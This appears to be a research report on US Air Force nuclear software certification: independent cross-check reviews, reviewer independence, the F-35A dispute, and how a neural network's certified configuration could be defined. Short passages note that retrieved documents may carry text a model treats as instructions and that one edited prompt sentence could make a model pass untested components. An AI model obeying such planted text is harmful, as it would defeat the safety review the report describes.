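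The military also tests whether command systems work reliably. According to Hayes's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026), a 2020 Strategic Command instruction sets out operational tests for nuclear weapon systems and for the reliability of command and control procedures. Such tests can show how often orders get through, but they provide much less evidence that a system will never produce a false warning or a misleading recommendation.

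### AI uses that US officers have proposed

Several officers have publicly supported using AI in these command systems. Trevithick (2025), in *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, reported proposals from a March 2025 panel and from earlier speeches by General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command. All the officers who addressed the issue said people must remain involved, and Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara said the president would always decide whether to use a nuclear weapon.

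Major General Ty Neuman, who directed strategic plans at Air Force Global Strike Command, proposed that AI choose the fastest and most secure path for a message from national leaders to the forces that would carry it out. If cryptography protected the message, the routing software could not change the order undetected, but it could delay or lose it. Losing an attack order would be a reliability failure, but losing an order to end an attack could have far worse consequences. An order to end an attack does not clearly count as a Safing Command, however, because it reaches a crew before anyone acts on the weapon.

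Neuman argued that a human operator could not work out which of many possible paths was safest. He also wanted a person to make sure the transmitted data was correct. An operator might be able to do that with cryptographic checks, but would struggle to notice that the AI had chosen a poor path.

Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using AI to predict maintenance needs, plan system upgrades and identify trends in cybersecurity. A tool that only scheduled inspections would probably need no nuclear safety review. If it also decided whether a critical component was fit to install, it would resemble the imagined test network and could need an NSATE.

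Cotton's proposals are closest to the decision. He wanted AI to help commanders process intelligence, understand the status of their forces and plan operations. In one example, his staff would give the president options within minutes instead of a couple of hours. This could leave more time for discussion, but only if the staff could also check the options quickly. Under the software manual's boundary, such a tool would probably not need nuclear safety design certification as long as a person, rather than the tool, acted on its advice.

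## Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis, step by step

A Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA) is the Air Force's strictest software review. Independent reviewers look for sabotage as well as mistakes. The Air Force has used outside reviewers since at least the Minuteman, a land-based missile whose development began in the late 1950s.

### Origins in the Minuteman programme

In July 1961 the Secretary of Defense sent the Secretary of the Air Force a memorandum on the Minuteman missile's "flexibility and safety". The memorandum is listed in an index in the U.S. Air Force's *Fletcher Committee Report* (2016), a collection of papers released decades later.

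At that time, equipment on the ground controlled most of what happened before a launch. *Software Validation Study* (Brosius, 1973) describes how this changed. Brosius worked for Autonetics, the company division that built the missile's guidance system and wrote its onboard computer's software. On the Minuteman II, which entered development in 1962, designers moved status monitoring and command and control from the ground equipment into that computer. Its memory grew from about 2,500 words (units of data) to 7,223, and the Minuteman III's computer held 14,137. A programming error or a planted instruction could now play a larger part in a launch.

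The Air Force had already decided to treat program tapes as hardware, which put every change under strict control. On the Minuteman II, an organization other than Autonetics also began to verify the software. According to Brosius, this outside check was very limited at first and was meant to add protection against unauthorized or inadvertent launch. It became established practice on the Minuteman III and covered more of the program.

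The contractors also searched for "launch actions", meaning deliberate acts by one person against a piece of equipment that could cause or contribute to an unauthorized launch. The Minuteman II study led to one minor change in the software's requirements, and the Minuteman III study led to none. The design may have been sound, but each contractor was looking for weaknesses in its own hardware and software.

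Brosius thought the development process had supported a highly successful weapon, but he called Autonetics's program testing "relatively unstructured, undisciplined" and only marginally adequate. Some safety requirements in the software specification were too general to verify.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Safety Certification Program* (1994) required a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA) for software that was a critical component, a part that needs special protection because tampering could affect a critical function. The reviewers had to be financially and managerially independent of the contractor, and the current rules also require technical independence. The reviewers concentrated on threats of unauthorized launch. They finished by comparing the delivered software, bit for bit, with the software they had analysed, and at least two authorized people had to be present.

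Engineers in other fields call similar work independent verification and validation, a comparison the U.S. Air Force's nuclear compatibility standard also makes. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) notes that industry defines that term in numerous ways. NSCCA covers only nuclear safety, but its reviewers must consider whether someone has sabotaged the software.

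### From objectives to tests

The current procedure is in the Department of the Air Force's software manual. It starts from the Certification Requirements Plan, which assigns safety requirements to the software. The Verification Organization, the independent body that conducts the review, turns these into two more detailed levels:

- **Nuclear Safety Objectives** are the high-level goals of the review. An objective may simply repeat a requirement from the plan.
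- **Nuclear Safety Requirements** are the most detailed statements that the reviewers check. They determine which tests, analyses and tools the reviewers need.

The reviewers trace the links in both directions. They work down from the plan to check that every assigned requirement has an objective and that every objective has at least one detailed requirement. They also work up from the detailed requirements to check that each one serves an objective and that every objective comes from the plan. Tracing can expose a requirement that somebody misread or invented, but not a danger that nobody wrote down, which is one reason an NSCCA also includes a search for unintended actions.

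The reviewers write a verification plan, which the Air Force Safety Center must approve before they carry it out. The plan lists each procedure and tool, describes how the reviewers will stay independent, and explains how they will protect the review from sabotage. They can submit the plan in parts.

The developer may have its own procedures for finding sabotage and unintended actions. The program office can give these to the reviewers only after the reviewers have written their own. If they saw the developer's procedures first, they might search the same places and miss the same things.

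### Examining and running the software

The reviewers work from the source code of the version that the program office expects to certify. They can use design documents and models, but can't rely on them alone, because the code may not do what its designers intended.

If the software is a modified version of a certified program, the reviewers must also analyse every component that interfaces with it. A change can be correct in itself and still disrupt another program that relied on the old behaviour. For new software, the reviewers may request access to connected programs if they see a potential safety impact.

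The Department of the Air Force considers analysis and inspection generally suitable for showing compliance, but notes that running software is more likely to reveal abnormal behaviour, especially in complex systems. Routine tests must use data that represent real operations, including the environments in the weapon's stockpile-to-target sequence.

For the final review, the production software must run on hardware equivalent to that in the fielded system, or on an emulation the reviewers can show is equivalent. Equivalence matters because two processors may handle the same interrupt or memory fault differently. If engineers move nuclear critical software to another processor or rebuild it with changed tools, the guidelines call for a further NSCCA, even if the source code stays the same. The reviewers then focus on the effects of the move or rebuild.

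### Rebuilding the executable

The reviewers compile the source code themselves and compare their executable with the delivered one, bit for bit. This can reveal changes that are not in the source code. If someone at the developer's site added an instruction to the executable after compilation, the source code would not contain it, but the two executables would differ. The reviewers could then find the addition by disassembling both executables, which means translating the ones and zeros back into processor instructions.

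A match does not rule out a compiler fault, because the developer and the reviewers should use the same compiler, which could introduce the same fault into both copies. The comparison also requires the build to give the same result each time, which may be harder to achieve when the result comes from training rather than compilation.

### Reporting what the reviewers find

When the reviewers find an error in the design, code or documentation of a release candidate, they write a discrepancy report that identifies the affected safety requirement. They send the report to the program office and may also send it to the Safety Center. The Safety Center, or an official acting for it, decides whether the error affects safety. If it does, the developer must correct it or reduce its effect.

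The report should not let the developer work out which procedure found the error. Reviewers could write, for example, that a cancelled signal becomes active again after a restart, without revealing exactly when they interrupted the power. Withholding this detail encourages the developer to find the underlying fault instead of fixing only the cases in the test, and makes it harder for a saboteur to learn where the reviewers look. However, an honest developer may need longer to reproduce the problem.

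If an error appears to show deliberate sabotage, the reviewers must report it directly to the Safety Center. Direct reporting means they do not have to rely on the program office to pass on the evidence, and a suspect is less likely to hear about it.

At the end, the reviewers send the Safety Center a verification report that gives the result of each procedure and the name of the person who carried it out. A summary goes into the Nuclear Surety Evaluation, the program office's case for certification.

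### The three reviews compared

The Air Force's other two reviews share parts of this procedure. A Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation (NSATE) also has independent reviewers and a rebuilt executable, but no search for sabotage. Nuclear Safety Regression Testing is much more limited.

| | NSCCA | NSATE | Regression testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Show that the software meets its safety requirements and contains no sabotage or dangerous unintended actions | Show that the software meets its safety requirements | Show that a change has not disturbed Critical Signals, including Safing Commands |
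| Who performs it | Independent reviewers | Independent reviewers | The developer, or an organization the program office chooses |
| Test procedures | The reviewers write their own | The reviewers may use the developer's | The developer's own tests |
| Tools | The reviewers acquire or develop them separately | The reviewers acquire or develop them separately | Shared with the developer |
| Test facilities | Shared only with justification and government-approved oversight, and never at the same time | May be shared, but not at the same time | Shared |
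| Security | Special measures against sabotage of the review, with records that nobody can forge or disown | Industry-standard measures | Industry-standard measures |
| Output | Verification plan and report | Verification plan and report | Test results |

In regression testing, the developer runs all its tests for whether Critical Signals operate only with authorization and Safing Commands always work. The developer also tests the connections between the changed program and software that would need a stricter review. The Department of the Air Force warns that tests of the whole system may be too broad to detect errors in these connections.

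Regression testing can be used, for example, when an update requires engineers to rebuild nuclear critical software without changing its source code. The developer should then provide evidence that the rebuilt software is identical to the certified version. A complex update may need regression testing for some components and an NSCCA or NSATE for others.

If the Safety Center wrongly judges a change unlikely to affect nuclear functions, the developer's own tests may be the only chance to find the problem before the software enters service.

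### Keeping the reviewers independent

The independence rules for NSCCA and NSATE are almost identical. The reviewers and the developer may not belong to the same company or government organization. If both are government teams, they may share a superior only at the level of a major command's commander or an agency's director. A manager directly responsible for both could face pressure to overlook an error that would delay delivery.

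Even so, the reviewers are not independent of the program office, which chooses them and is also responsible for getting the system built. The Safety Center provides some protection by approving the choice and receiving the verification report directly. The program office should also give the Center a review of the team's activities at least once a year. Applying these rules can still cause disputes, as it did over the F-35A's reviewers.

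Under a cooling-off rule, the developer may not employ a former reviewer on the same program for at least three years, or for the length of the most recent release cycle if that was longer. Without the extension, a former reviewer could join the developer while the review team was still using methods that person knew. The rule also makes reviewers less tempted to go easy on a possible future employer, although they may still work for the same contractor on a different program. It does not cover a programmer who joins the reviewers and then examines their own code. The general requirement for technical independence might prevent this, but the manual does not address it specifically.

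All reviewers must sign nondisclosure agreements covering their requirements, procedures and methods. The Verification Organization may not share its plans or test data with the developer. NSATE reviewers who improve one of the developer's procedures may not give the developer the improved version.

In ordinary software projects, testers often share their tests early so that programmers can fix errors before doing so becomes expensive. Because nuclear testers keep theirs secret, developers have to rely more on their own tests, which the manual requires them to run frequently and automatically.

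The reviewers must also assemble their own tools. The developer should supply only what the reviewers need to reproduce its working environment, and they should get everything else from the original provider. Otherwise, a faulty or altered tool could cause both teams to miss the same error.

The Minuteman III shows how shared assumptions can weaken a test. Brosius described how engineers developed its flight program, targeting program and flight simulator at the same time, and designed the simulator largely to make the other two work together. When a simulated missile missed, any of the three could be at fault, and independently verifying the simulator was "essentially impossible".

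### A worked example: prearm consent

In this hypothetical example, a bomber's crew gives prearm consent with a cockpit control and can withdraw it at any time before release. The requirements below follow the Department of the Air Force's manual, but the numbers are illustrative.

The reviewers might start with the objective that prearm consent is active only while an authorized crew member intends it to be. They could derive three requirements from this:

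1. **Giving consent:** the software sends the consent signal only after a deliberate crew action, and only if every precondition is met.
2. **Withdrawing consent:** a single crew action cancels the signal within 200 milliseconds, whatever else the software is doing.
3. **Faults:** no restart, loss of power, or memory error of one or two bits can turn "no consent" into "consent".

#### Giving consent

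Suppose sending the signal requires five conditions: the program has loaded correctly, it has detected no unresolved fault, the crew member has control of the weapon system, the display is in weapon-control mode, and the crew member has operated the consent control.

The positive test meets all five conditions and checks that the software sends the signal. Each condition can be true or false, so there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The reviewers can run the other 31 as negative tests and check that the software never sends the signal. They would also press the same button repeatedly, because the manual does not allow repeated presses of one button to switch prearm consent on and off.

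These tests do not cover timing. A fault could occur after the software checks the conditions but before it sends the signal. The reviewers therefore trace every path in the source code that leads to the signal. The manual makes this easier by requiring the lowest-level routine that sends a Critical Signal to have no other purpose and to check the preconditions itself.

The reviewers can then trigger faults and interruptions at the points where these seem most dangerous. Autonetics's testers did something similar on the Minuteman III, and Brosius called their choice of danger points "a rather subjective process". Source code analysis can better inform the choice, but reviewers may still overlook a combination of events.

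#### Withdrawing consent

A failure to pass on a withdrawal of consent could leave the weapon prearmed, so this function has to work every time. The reviewers withdraw consent at each stage of the sequence and measure how long the software takes to cancel the signal. They repeat the test while other messages are waiting, because Safing Commands must take priority. They also calculate the worst case from the source code and hardware timings, because ordinary tests might never produce all the maximum delays at once. If reading the control takes at most 20 milliseconds, finishing the current task 60 and sending the command 40, the total is 120 milliseconds, within the limit.

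The bomber also has the "keep alive" device that the manual suggests, set to cut off prearm consent after 100 milliseconds without a message. The obvious test is to halt the processor and check that the device cuts off consent.

But this could miss a design flaw. Suppose a timer sends the "keep alive" messages while a different part of the program handles withdrawals. If that part froze, the timer would keep sending messages and the device would leave consent active. The reviewers could find this flaw by reading the code, or by freezing only the part that handles withdrawals.

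#### Faults

If the software stored consent as a single bit, one memory error could change "no consent" to "consent". The manual requires more complex patterns for the two states, which must differ in as many bits as possible without being exact opposites.

For example, the software could use 01101001 for consent and 10010101 for no consent. These patterns differ in six positions, a count called their Hamming distance. An error would have to flip exactly those six bits to turn "no consent" into "consent". Errors of one or two bits would produce an invalid pattern, which the software could reject.

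There are 2⁸ = 256 possible 8-bit patterns. The reviewers can load all 254 invalid ones and check that the software returns to a safe state each time. This covers every possible value of the stored pattern, but not every moment at which it could change.

If a fault replaced the pattern with a random one, the chance of getting the consent pattern would be 1 in 256. A 32-bit pattern would reduce this to about 1 in 4.3 billion. Testing all its possible values at a million per second would take about 72 minutes.

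Restarts are harder to test completely because power can fail at any moment. The reviewers cut the power at many points in the sequence and check that the software always restarts with the value set to "no consent". They also check in the source code that the startup routine sets this value before any other routine can read it.

#### From a discovered error to a new version

If consent is still active after one of these restarts, the reviewers write a discrepancy report against the requirement on faults. The program office tells the developer about the unsafe result but does not say when the reviewers cut the power.

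Once the developer has corrected the program, the reviewers analyse the new version and the components that interface with it. They repeat the relevant tests, compile the corrected source code and compare the result with the new executable. Because this is an NSCCA, they also look for any code planted to give consent without the crew's action.

### Cost, time and staffing

Even this small example requires a second group of experts to reproduce the developer's environment, obtain tools and write its own tests. Analytic Design Laboratories described NSCCA as expensive because the work is difficult and specialized. It also said reviewers struggle to know when to stop analysing existing code. A change to one program may affect a second, which then affects a third. Analysing only the components that interface directly with the change could miss the effect on the third program, but following every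 possible effect could mean reviewing the whole system again.

Reviewers can save time by working during development and submitting their report in stages. But their final tests and comparison must use the finished version, so a late correction can force them to repeat work. The independence rules also mean a program needs more specialists, because the people who develop the software can't be the ones who review it.

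The Air Force Scientific Advisory Board studied nuclear certification in 2017. Its chair wanted to know to what extent existing methods would work for modern networked systems (Government Executive, 2016).

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the board recommended that the Air Force give the Nuclear Weapons Center, the Safety Center and the program offices enough resources to support modernization. It also called for policies on cybersecurity in nuclear systems, more emphasis on reliability, and work with the National Security Agency on ways to measure resilience to cyberattacks.

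The secretary of the Air Force gave Lieutenant General Jack Weinstein, who oversaw nuclear matters at Air Force headquarters, 30 days to plan how to carry out the recommendations. In 2018 Weinstein said the service had made the plan and was working to hire "the right people". The magazine noted that the Air Force had last certified such a system, the B-2 bomber, in the early 1990s. Many of the people who had certified a completely new system had probably moved on or retired by 2018.

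These recommendations suggest that staffing was a concern but do not show how large any shortage was. They applied to the offices that manage and approve certification, not the organizations that review the code. More staff at the Safety Center could speed up decisions without adding qualified reviewers.

### How well does it find errors?

Little public evidence exists on how many errors NSCCA finds or misses. A clean report is therefore hard to interpret, because the software may have no serious errors or the reviewers may have missed them. Analytic Design Laboratories claimed that narrower reviews had missed problems, but without details, that claim cannot be used to estimate an error rate.

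After the Minuteman III's first test flight, engineers found several relatively minor errors in the flight program, according to Brosius, including an incorrect sign in a control equation. Careful study of the simulation results could have revealed errors before the flight, but the results were long printed listings that were hard to use. Autonetics later added graphs and tables. The developer's own checks missed these errors under heavy schedule pressure, so the errors do not show how well an independent NSCCA would have performed.

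The Air Force could measure the method's performance by planting harmless errors in a test version and counting how many the reviewers found. It could also have two teams review the same program separately. Suppose Team A finds 20 errors, Team B finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. Team B has found half of Team A's errors. If it has also found half of all the errors, the program contains about 30. The teams have found 25 different errors between them, so about five remain.

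This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all errors are equally easy to find. In practice, some errors are more obvious than others, and both teams will tend to find those. The overlap between their lists would then be larger than the calculation assumes, and the estimate of remaining errors would be too low. Both teams could also miss well-hidden sabotage, and the estimate would not reflect it.

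## The certified configuration and what it would contain for a neural network

A review covers only the version of the software the reviewers examined. If a programmer fixed a bug the following week, or a technician loaded last year's version by mistake, the review would no longer apply to the software in the weapon system. The Air Force therefore tries to make sure that crews use the certified configuration, the exact software, data and settings that passed review.

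The contents of the certified configuration are fairly clear for ordinary code but less clear for a neural network. They determine which changes would require the software to be reviewed again.

### Fixing the approved version

The program office must submit a complete release. Under the Department of the Air Force's software manual, the Safety Center may reject a "partial" release, such as one with known defects that the office plans to correct later. The Center certifies the release as a whole, so submitting early gains nothing. The developer can still deliver work in stages while building the software, but the version submitted for certification must meet every requirement unless officials approve a deviation from a particular one.

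The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center records approved items in the Master Nuclear Certification List, an online database. The list is the Department of the Air Force's sole authority on whether equipment, software or a facility is certified. An item marked "Design" has passed only design certification, while one marked "Nuclear" has also completed the operational steps. The Center updates the list on the last working day of each month, or sooner if operations require it, and units with a nuclear mission must review the changes at least monthly. An entry can include restrictions, even on a single damaged item identified by serial number.

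Units check once a year that the data plates on their certified support equipment match the list. Software needs a stronger check because two different files can carry the same version number. The software manual requires the certified and operational configurations to be identical, and suggests a bit-for-bit comparison. Engineers in other fields often compare short fingerprints instead. A function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and changing one bit of the file normally gives a completely different number.

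The file also needs protection on its way to the weapon system. If it travels by radio or over an outside network, the developer has to use encryption, digital signatures or a similar method. The developer can also put it on a write-once disc, which must be new, recorded in one session and then closed to further recording. The developer then compares the copy with the original, using different software from the program that wrote the disc, because a faulty writing program might fail to detect its own errors.

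Each time the system starts, it must load and verify all its program instructions, programming files and initialization files before it runs. It treats the load as failed until it receives confirmation, and it reports the result to the crew. The manual also requires a method such as secure boot to keep out untrusted programs. In secure boot, the processor first runs a small program that is very hard to alter. That program checks the digital signature on the next one before starting it, and the checks continue up to the main application. If the software later detects an unauthorized change to its executable code, it must stop all Critical Signals and return to a safe state.

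### Guarding critical components

Some parts also need physical protection. The Department of the Air Force's surety instruction defines a critical component as hardware or software that could lead to an unauthorized or accidental step towards using a nuclear weapon, or to an attack on the wrong target, if someone bypassed, activated or tampered with it. The Master Nuclear Certification List identifies each of these components as critical, and the National Security Agency can request the same status for items it supplies.

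Design certification covers a type of component. The program office must arrange an NSCCA or NSATE for any critical software. A further check, which the Air Force calls OPCERT, covers each individual item. Before a guidance computer goes into a missile, for example, technicians would follow an approved procedure to confirm that that computer works as its certified design should. OPCERT is separate from the operational certification of a unit and its personnel.

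The unit that holds a critical component labels both the component and its shipping container, and covers the label whenever the component is not certified for use. Nobody may mark the outside of a building or aircraft in a way that reveals a critical component inside.

Two-person control can last from the component's production to its destruction, or cover only part of that time. A violation occurs when a lone person has had the opportunity to tamper, even if that person did nothing. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) described two-person control as a way to ensure that a lone individual cannot perform an unauthorized act. The current instruction describes it as a way to minimize and detect opportunities for such an act. The newer wording is weaker but probably more realistic, since two people can collude or miss the same thing.

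Seals help show whether someone has had access. One type is a piece of soft material that a technician crimps with a controlled die, which leaves a distinctive mark. Another locks permanently and carries a serial number. Both attach by wire to a switch, cover, handle or lever. The National Security Agency develops tamper detection indicators to protect the inside of a component. The people who store seals and indicators may not be the ones who install them. If a unit finds a broken seal, it must keep control of the system, investigate, and check the system's integrity before resealing it.

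A certified component that is not under two-person control needs either tamper detection indicators or secure storage. For storage, the Department of the Air Force's 2020 text of the instruction calls for a reinforced concrete vault or approved container, locks that no one can open alone, motion detectors, and sensors that cover every opening larger than 96 square inches (about 620 square centimetres). The alarms report to a post that is always staffed. Indicators cannot replace two-person control if an operational code passes through the component and nobody can overwrite it.

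A component can lose its certified status in several ways. When a unit takes one out of service, it removes any codes and classified material before ending two-person control. An improperly stored component must be decertified unless an investigation positively rules out tampering. Connecting a component to an uncertified interface also requires decertification. The Safety Center can also withdraw design certification if analysis, testing or experience shows that an item is not safe enough.

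These measures protect the device that stores software, and could protect one that stores a neural network in the same way. But they can only preserve a configuration that somebody has already defined.

### What belongs in a neural network's configuration

The Air Force's public rules do not define the certified configuration of a neural network, so any list of its contents has to be inferred from rules meant for ordinary programs. The Department of the Air Force's software manual defines software in a way that appears to cover weights as well as scripts and configuration files. The surety instruction supports this reading because it defines critical software to include applications "and associated data". This is an interpretation, not a ruling by the Safety Center.

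The table extends this interpretation to other things that can affect a network. A language model may depend on all of them, while a small network that classifies radar returns would have no prompt or retrieved documents.

| Part | What could happen if the configuration left it out | Closest match in the software manual |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The network could behave completely differently with the same program | Data file or external parameter |
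| Architecture: the size, order and type of the layers | The same weights could feed a different calculation | Source code or configuration file |
| Input processing | The network could receive different numbers for the same scene | Source code |
| Numerical library: ready-made routines for the arithmetic | Different rounding could tip a close decision | Source code, which the developer must fully review if it comes from outside |
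| Compiler | A rebuild could reorder the arithmetic or introduce a fault | Changed tools, which call for a new review |
| Processor | The same program could round numbers or handle faults differently | New hardware, which calls for a new review |
| Prompt: standing text instructions | Someone could change the model's task by editing a sentence | Configuration or data file |
| Retrieved documents | The same question could get a different answer | Data file if the system stores them, otherwise incoming data |
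| Sampling settings: how randomly the model picks each word | Answers could become more or less variable | Configuration file |
| Training data | The fielded network would stay the same, but reviewers could not look for corrupted examples | No clear match |
| Training code | The fielded network would stay the same, but nobody could repeat the training | Possibly a development tool |

Input processing is easy to overlook when defining the certified configuration. Suppose engineers trained a network on images with brightness values from 0 to 1, and a later version of the camera software supplied values from 0 to 255. Every input would be 255 times too large, but comparing the weights would not reveal the error.

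Documents that the model retrieves make it harder to say where the configuration ends. Reviewers do not certify a program's future inputs, such as tomorrow's radar returns. They can certify a fixed library of maintenance manuals together with the software it comes with. But if staff add documents every day, reviewers would have to show that the model handles unfamiliar documents safely, which is much harder because a document can contain text that the model treats as an instruction.

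Training data and training code do not run in the weapon system, so leaving them out of the certified configuration would not allow the fielded software to change. They matter because they explain where the weights came from. The manual treats compilers similarly. It does not require them to be certified, but developers should use mature tools from reputable suppliers. Developers must also keep source code, finished software and verification tools in a secure system that records changes so that nobody can forge the records or deny changes they made.

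For a neural network, it would be sensible to keep two lists. The first would contain everything that runs, and the fielded copy would have to match it exactly. The second would contain the training data, training code and intermediate versions of the weights, so that reviewers could investigate the network's origins even if repeating the training did not produce identical weights.

Under the manual's memory rules, the processor can read and run instructions and read constants, but it can overwrite only variables. If the weights are stored as constants, the hardware can block attempts to alter them during operation.

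The rule on detecting unauthorized changes during operation mentions only executable code. It would need to cover the weights too, because changes to them could be just as serious. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping one bit can turn a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The manual requires memory that corrects single-bit errors, which would fix an accidental flip like this but would not stop an attacker from writing a valid new value.

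Verifying the weights at each start would take a fraction of a second for a small network. A model with 70 billion two-byte weights fills 140 gigabytes. Just reading that much data at 2 gigabytes per second takes 70 seconds, which could be too long for a system that has to recover quickly from a restart.

### Quantization, prompts and fine-tuning

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model needs less memory. Suppose a network accepts an input when 0.437*a* − 0.221*b* is positive. For *a* = 100 and *b* = 198, the result is −0.058, so it rejects the input. If engineers round the weights to 0.44 and −0.22, the result becomes 0.44 and the network accepts it. Most answers would probably stay the same, but those with results near zero could change.

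A quantized model would therefore be a new configuration, even though it came directly from the certified weights. The closest existing rule covers software rebuilt with changed tools. Reviewers could run both versions on the same inputs and study every disagreement, but they could not try every input.

Changing a language model's prompt does not change its weights. Suppose a model helps a maintenance crew decide whether a component is fit to install, and it is prompted to treat a missing reading as a failure. If someone changes "a failure" to "normal" in the prompt, the model could start passing components that nobody has fully tested. Reviewers can see this edit immediately, but its effects are harder to predict because one changed sentence may also affect answers on other subjects.

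Fine-tuning can also leave the original weights file untouched. In one common method, engineers keep the original table of weights *W* and train two smaller tables, *A* and *B*. The network then uses *W* + *BA*. If *W* is 1,000 by 1,000, *B* might be 1,000 by 8 and *A* might be 8 by 1,000. Together, *A* and *B* contain only 16,000 numbers, but their product has a million entries, so every weight the network uses can change even though a check of *W* alone would still find a match.

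### Tracing the effects of a change

When a programmer changes one line of code, reviewers can often work out what else it might affect. Suppose a program blocks a release when the altitude is "less than 300", and the programmer changes this to "300 or less". Only the result at exactly 300 changes. Reviewers can then search for every routine that uses this result by following the connections in the code, though this may take a long time.

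Retraining is different because one correction can change every weight. For example, a tiny network might have the output *y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 2. For the input (1, 1) it gives 3, but the correct answer is 4. One training step on the squared error, with a step size of 0.1, raises both weights by 0.2. The output for (1, 1) improves to 3.4, but the output for (10, 0) also changes, from 10 to 12, even though that input was not used in training.

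Engineers can run the old and new versions of a full-sized network on thousands of test inputs and count the outputs that differ. They have no general way to list the untested inputs whose outputs also changed. Freezing most layers during retraining limits which weights change, but a change in even one layer can affect the output for every input.

### A model that learns in service

The Department of the Air Force's manual prohibits software that can modify "its own instructions" or those of another application. Read literally, the rule might still allow a neural network to learn in service, because learning changes the network's weights but not the processor's instructions to multiply and add.

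The literal reading is defensible, because ordinary software constantly changes its own data. A navigation program, for example, keeps correcting its estimate of a missile's position, and nobody considers it a new program each time. But reviewers can usually tell in advance, by reading the navigation program, how it will use any new estimate. Reading the formula that updates a network's weights tells them little about how the network will behave with the new weights.

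Other rules probably settle the matter. If the weights are part of the certified configuration, the fielded copy stops matching it as soon as the network learns. At the check on each start, either the system would reload the certified weights and lose what the network had learned, or the new weights would fail verification. To keep the new weights, the system would have to approve them itself or wait for someone else to do so.

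Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, proposed a framework for replacing weights in service. They work for the US Navy and intended it for automatic tracking on the decks of aircraft carriers and amphibious assault ships. Each network has a reserved set of weights and an active set that can keep changing. The system replaces the reserved weights with the active ones only under three conditions:

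- A person approves the replacement, unless operators have turned this requirement off.
- The new weights meet the safety and performance standards.
- The current weights fail those standards, or they perform worse than the new ones and the system is set to maximize performance.

The researchers tested the framework on small images of digits, which they rotated to simulate changing conditions. A network trained on rotations of up to 10 degrees correctly classified every test image rotated 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% of those rotated 90 to 120 degrees. Retraining the network during operation helped when the images changed slowly, but made no significant difference when they changed quickly.

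These results show why a fixed model can itself become a safety problem when conditions change. But the framework could not measure accuracy directly on live data, so it relied on indirect signs of confidence. Retraining also risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a network gets worse at tasks it had already learned. Goodman and colleagues left experiments on certification for future work. Under the Air Force's rules, each replacement would put into service a configuration that independent reviewers had not examined.

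### A model that its vendor can update

A hosted model runs on its vendor's computers, and customers use it over a network. The vendor could replace the weights, quantize them, edit a hidden prompt or move to new processors without changing the model's name. The Air Force would have no file to compare with the certified version. It could ask the model the same test questions every day, but this would miss changes that affected only the answers to other questions. A contract could require the vendor to announce updates, but the Air Force would have to trust the vendor to do so.

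To satisfy the rules, the Air Force would probably need its own copy of the complete system, which it could freeze and run on certified hardware. This is possible for models with downloadable weights, and for others if the vendor agrees. However, the copy would no longer receive the vendor's corrections automatically, and each correction would need certification before use.

### Frozen models in aviation and planned changes in medicine

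Civil aviation authorities have also favoured frozen models. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that finish learning before approval. The agency asks applicants to manage the records of a model's whole life cycle with baselines, change control and archiving. Its guidance covers how the model was developed, as well as what finally runs, more clearly than the Air Force's text does.

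SAE International and EUROCAE, two organizations that write aviation standards, have worked on a joint standard for machine learning (ARP6983/ED-324). Its drafts also focus on models that do not learn in service. They distinguish the trained model from the version that runs on the aircraft's computer, and link the two with a detailed description of the model. The aircraft version may replicate the model exactly or approximate it within stated limits. Engineers can therefore justify quantization if they show that the differences it introduces stay within those limits.

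The US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers make planned changes to a medical device without a new submission if they follow a plan the agency approved along with the device. A 2022 law authorized these predetermined change control plans, and the agency issued final guidance on them for devices with AI in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes, explains how it will retrain, test and release each new version, and assesses the benefits and risks. For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain a network on images from new scanners and release the result only if it still detects a stated share of tumours.

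The agency therefore approves a procedure for making new versions, while the Air Force approves one particular version. Using such a plan for nuclear critical software would replace the independent review the Air Force now requires with the developer's tests. Average performance is also a weaker guide for a weapon, because a retrained network could make fewer mistakes overall and still make a new one that sends a Critical Signal without authorization.

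A more limited plan might work. The Air Force could agree in advance on the training data, tests and acceptance limits for each update, while independent reviewers still examined every new version before it entered service. This would save only the time spent deciding how to review each update.

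## Software updates and the certification of the F-35A

A certified configuration stays fixed, but developers of modern aircraft keep releasing new software. The Air Force had to deal with both when it certified Lockheed Martin's F-35A stealth fighter to carry the B61-12 nuclear bomb. The certification also led to an unusually public dispute over whether the aircraft's software reviewers were independent.

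### From the last test drops to certification

The B61-12 is a refurbished version of a bomb that entered the US stockpile in 1968. In September 2021, two F-35As dropped non-nuclear copies of it over a test range in Nevada. They completed a series of ten guided test releases, according to the F-35 Joint Program Office's *F-35A Completes Key Milestone with release of B61-12 Joint Test Assemblies (JTAs)* (2021).

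These drops tested whether the aircraft could carry and release the bomb, but they could not show how rarely something would go wrong. Even ten releases without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence. Evidence that the software would never release a bomb without consent had to come mainly from the independent review.

The commander of the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center approved the F-35A's design certification on 29 September 2022. Operational certification followed on 12 October 2023, ahead of a January 2024 deadline that US officials had promised NATO allies, according to Breaking Defense's *F-35A officially certified to carry nuclear bomb*. The certification covers only F-35As at designated units carrying the B61-12.

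### The dispute over the reviewers

In June 2021 an independent team completed its report on version 30P06.041 of the F-35A's software. That October, the head of weapons safety at the Air Force Safety Center sent the Pentagon a memorandum alleging a "violation of independence". The main public account of what followed is the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Air Force's Nuclear Design Certification* (2024). It calls the review independent verification and validation but does not specify whether the review was an NSCCA or an NSATE, both of which require independent reviewers.

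Redactions hide many of the Safety Center's specific allegations. However, the Center's comments at the end of the evaluation quote the reviewers' own report, which describes how much they relied on Lockheed Martin:

- The company helped them find the relevant parts of the software.
- It was "reluctant to provide full access to the source code and laboratories". It gave them the source code for the nuclear role and made staff from each software area available.
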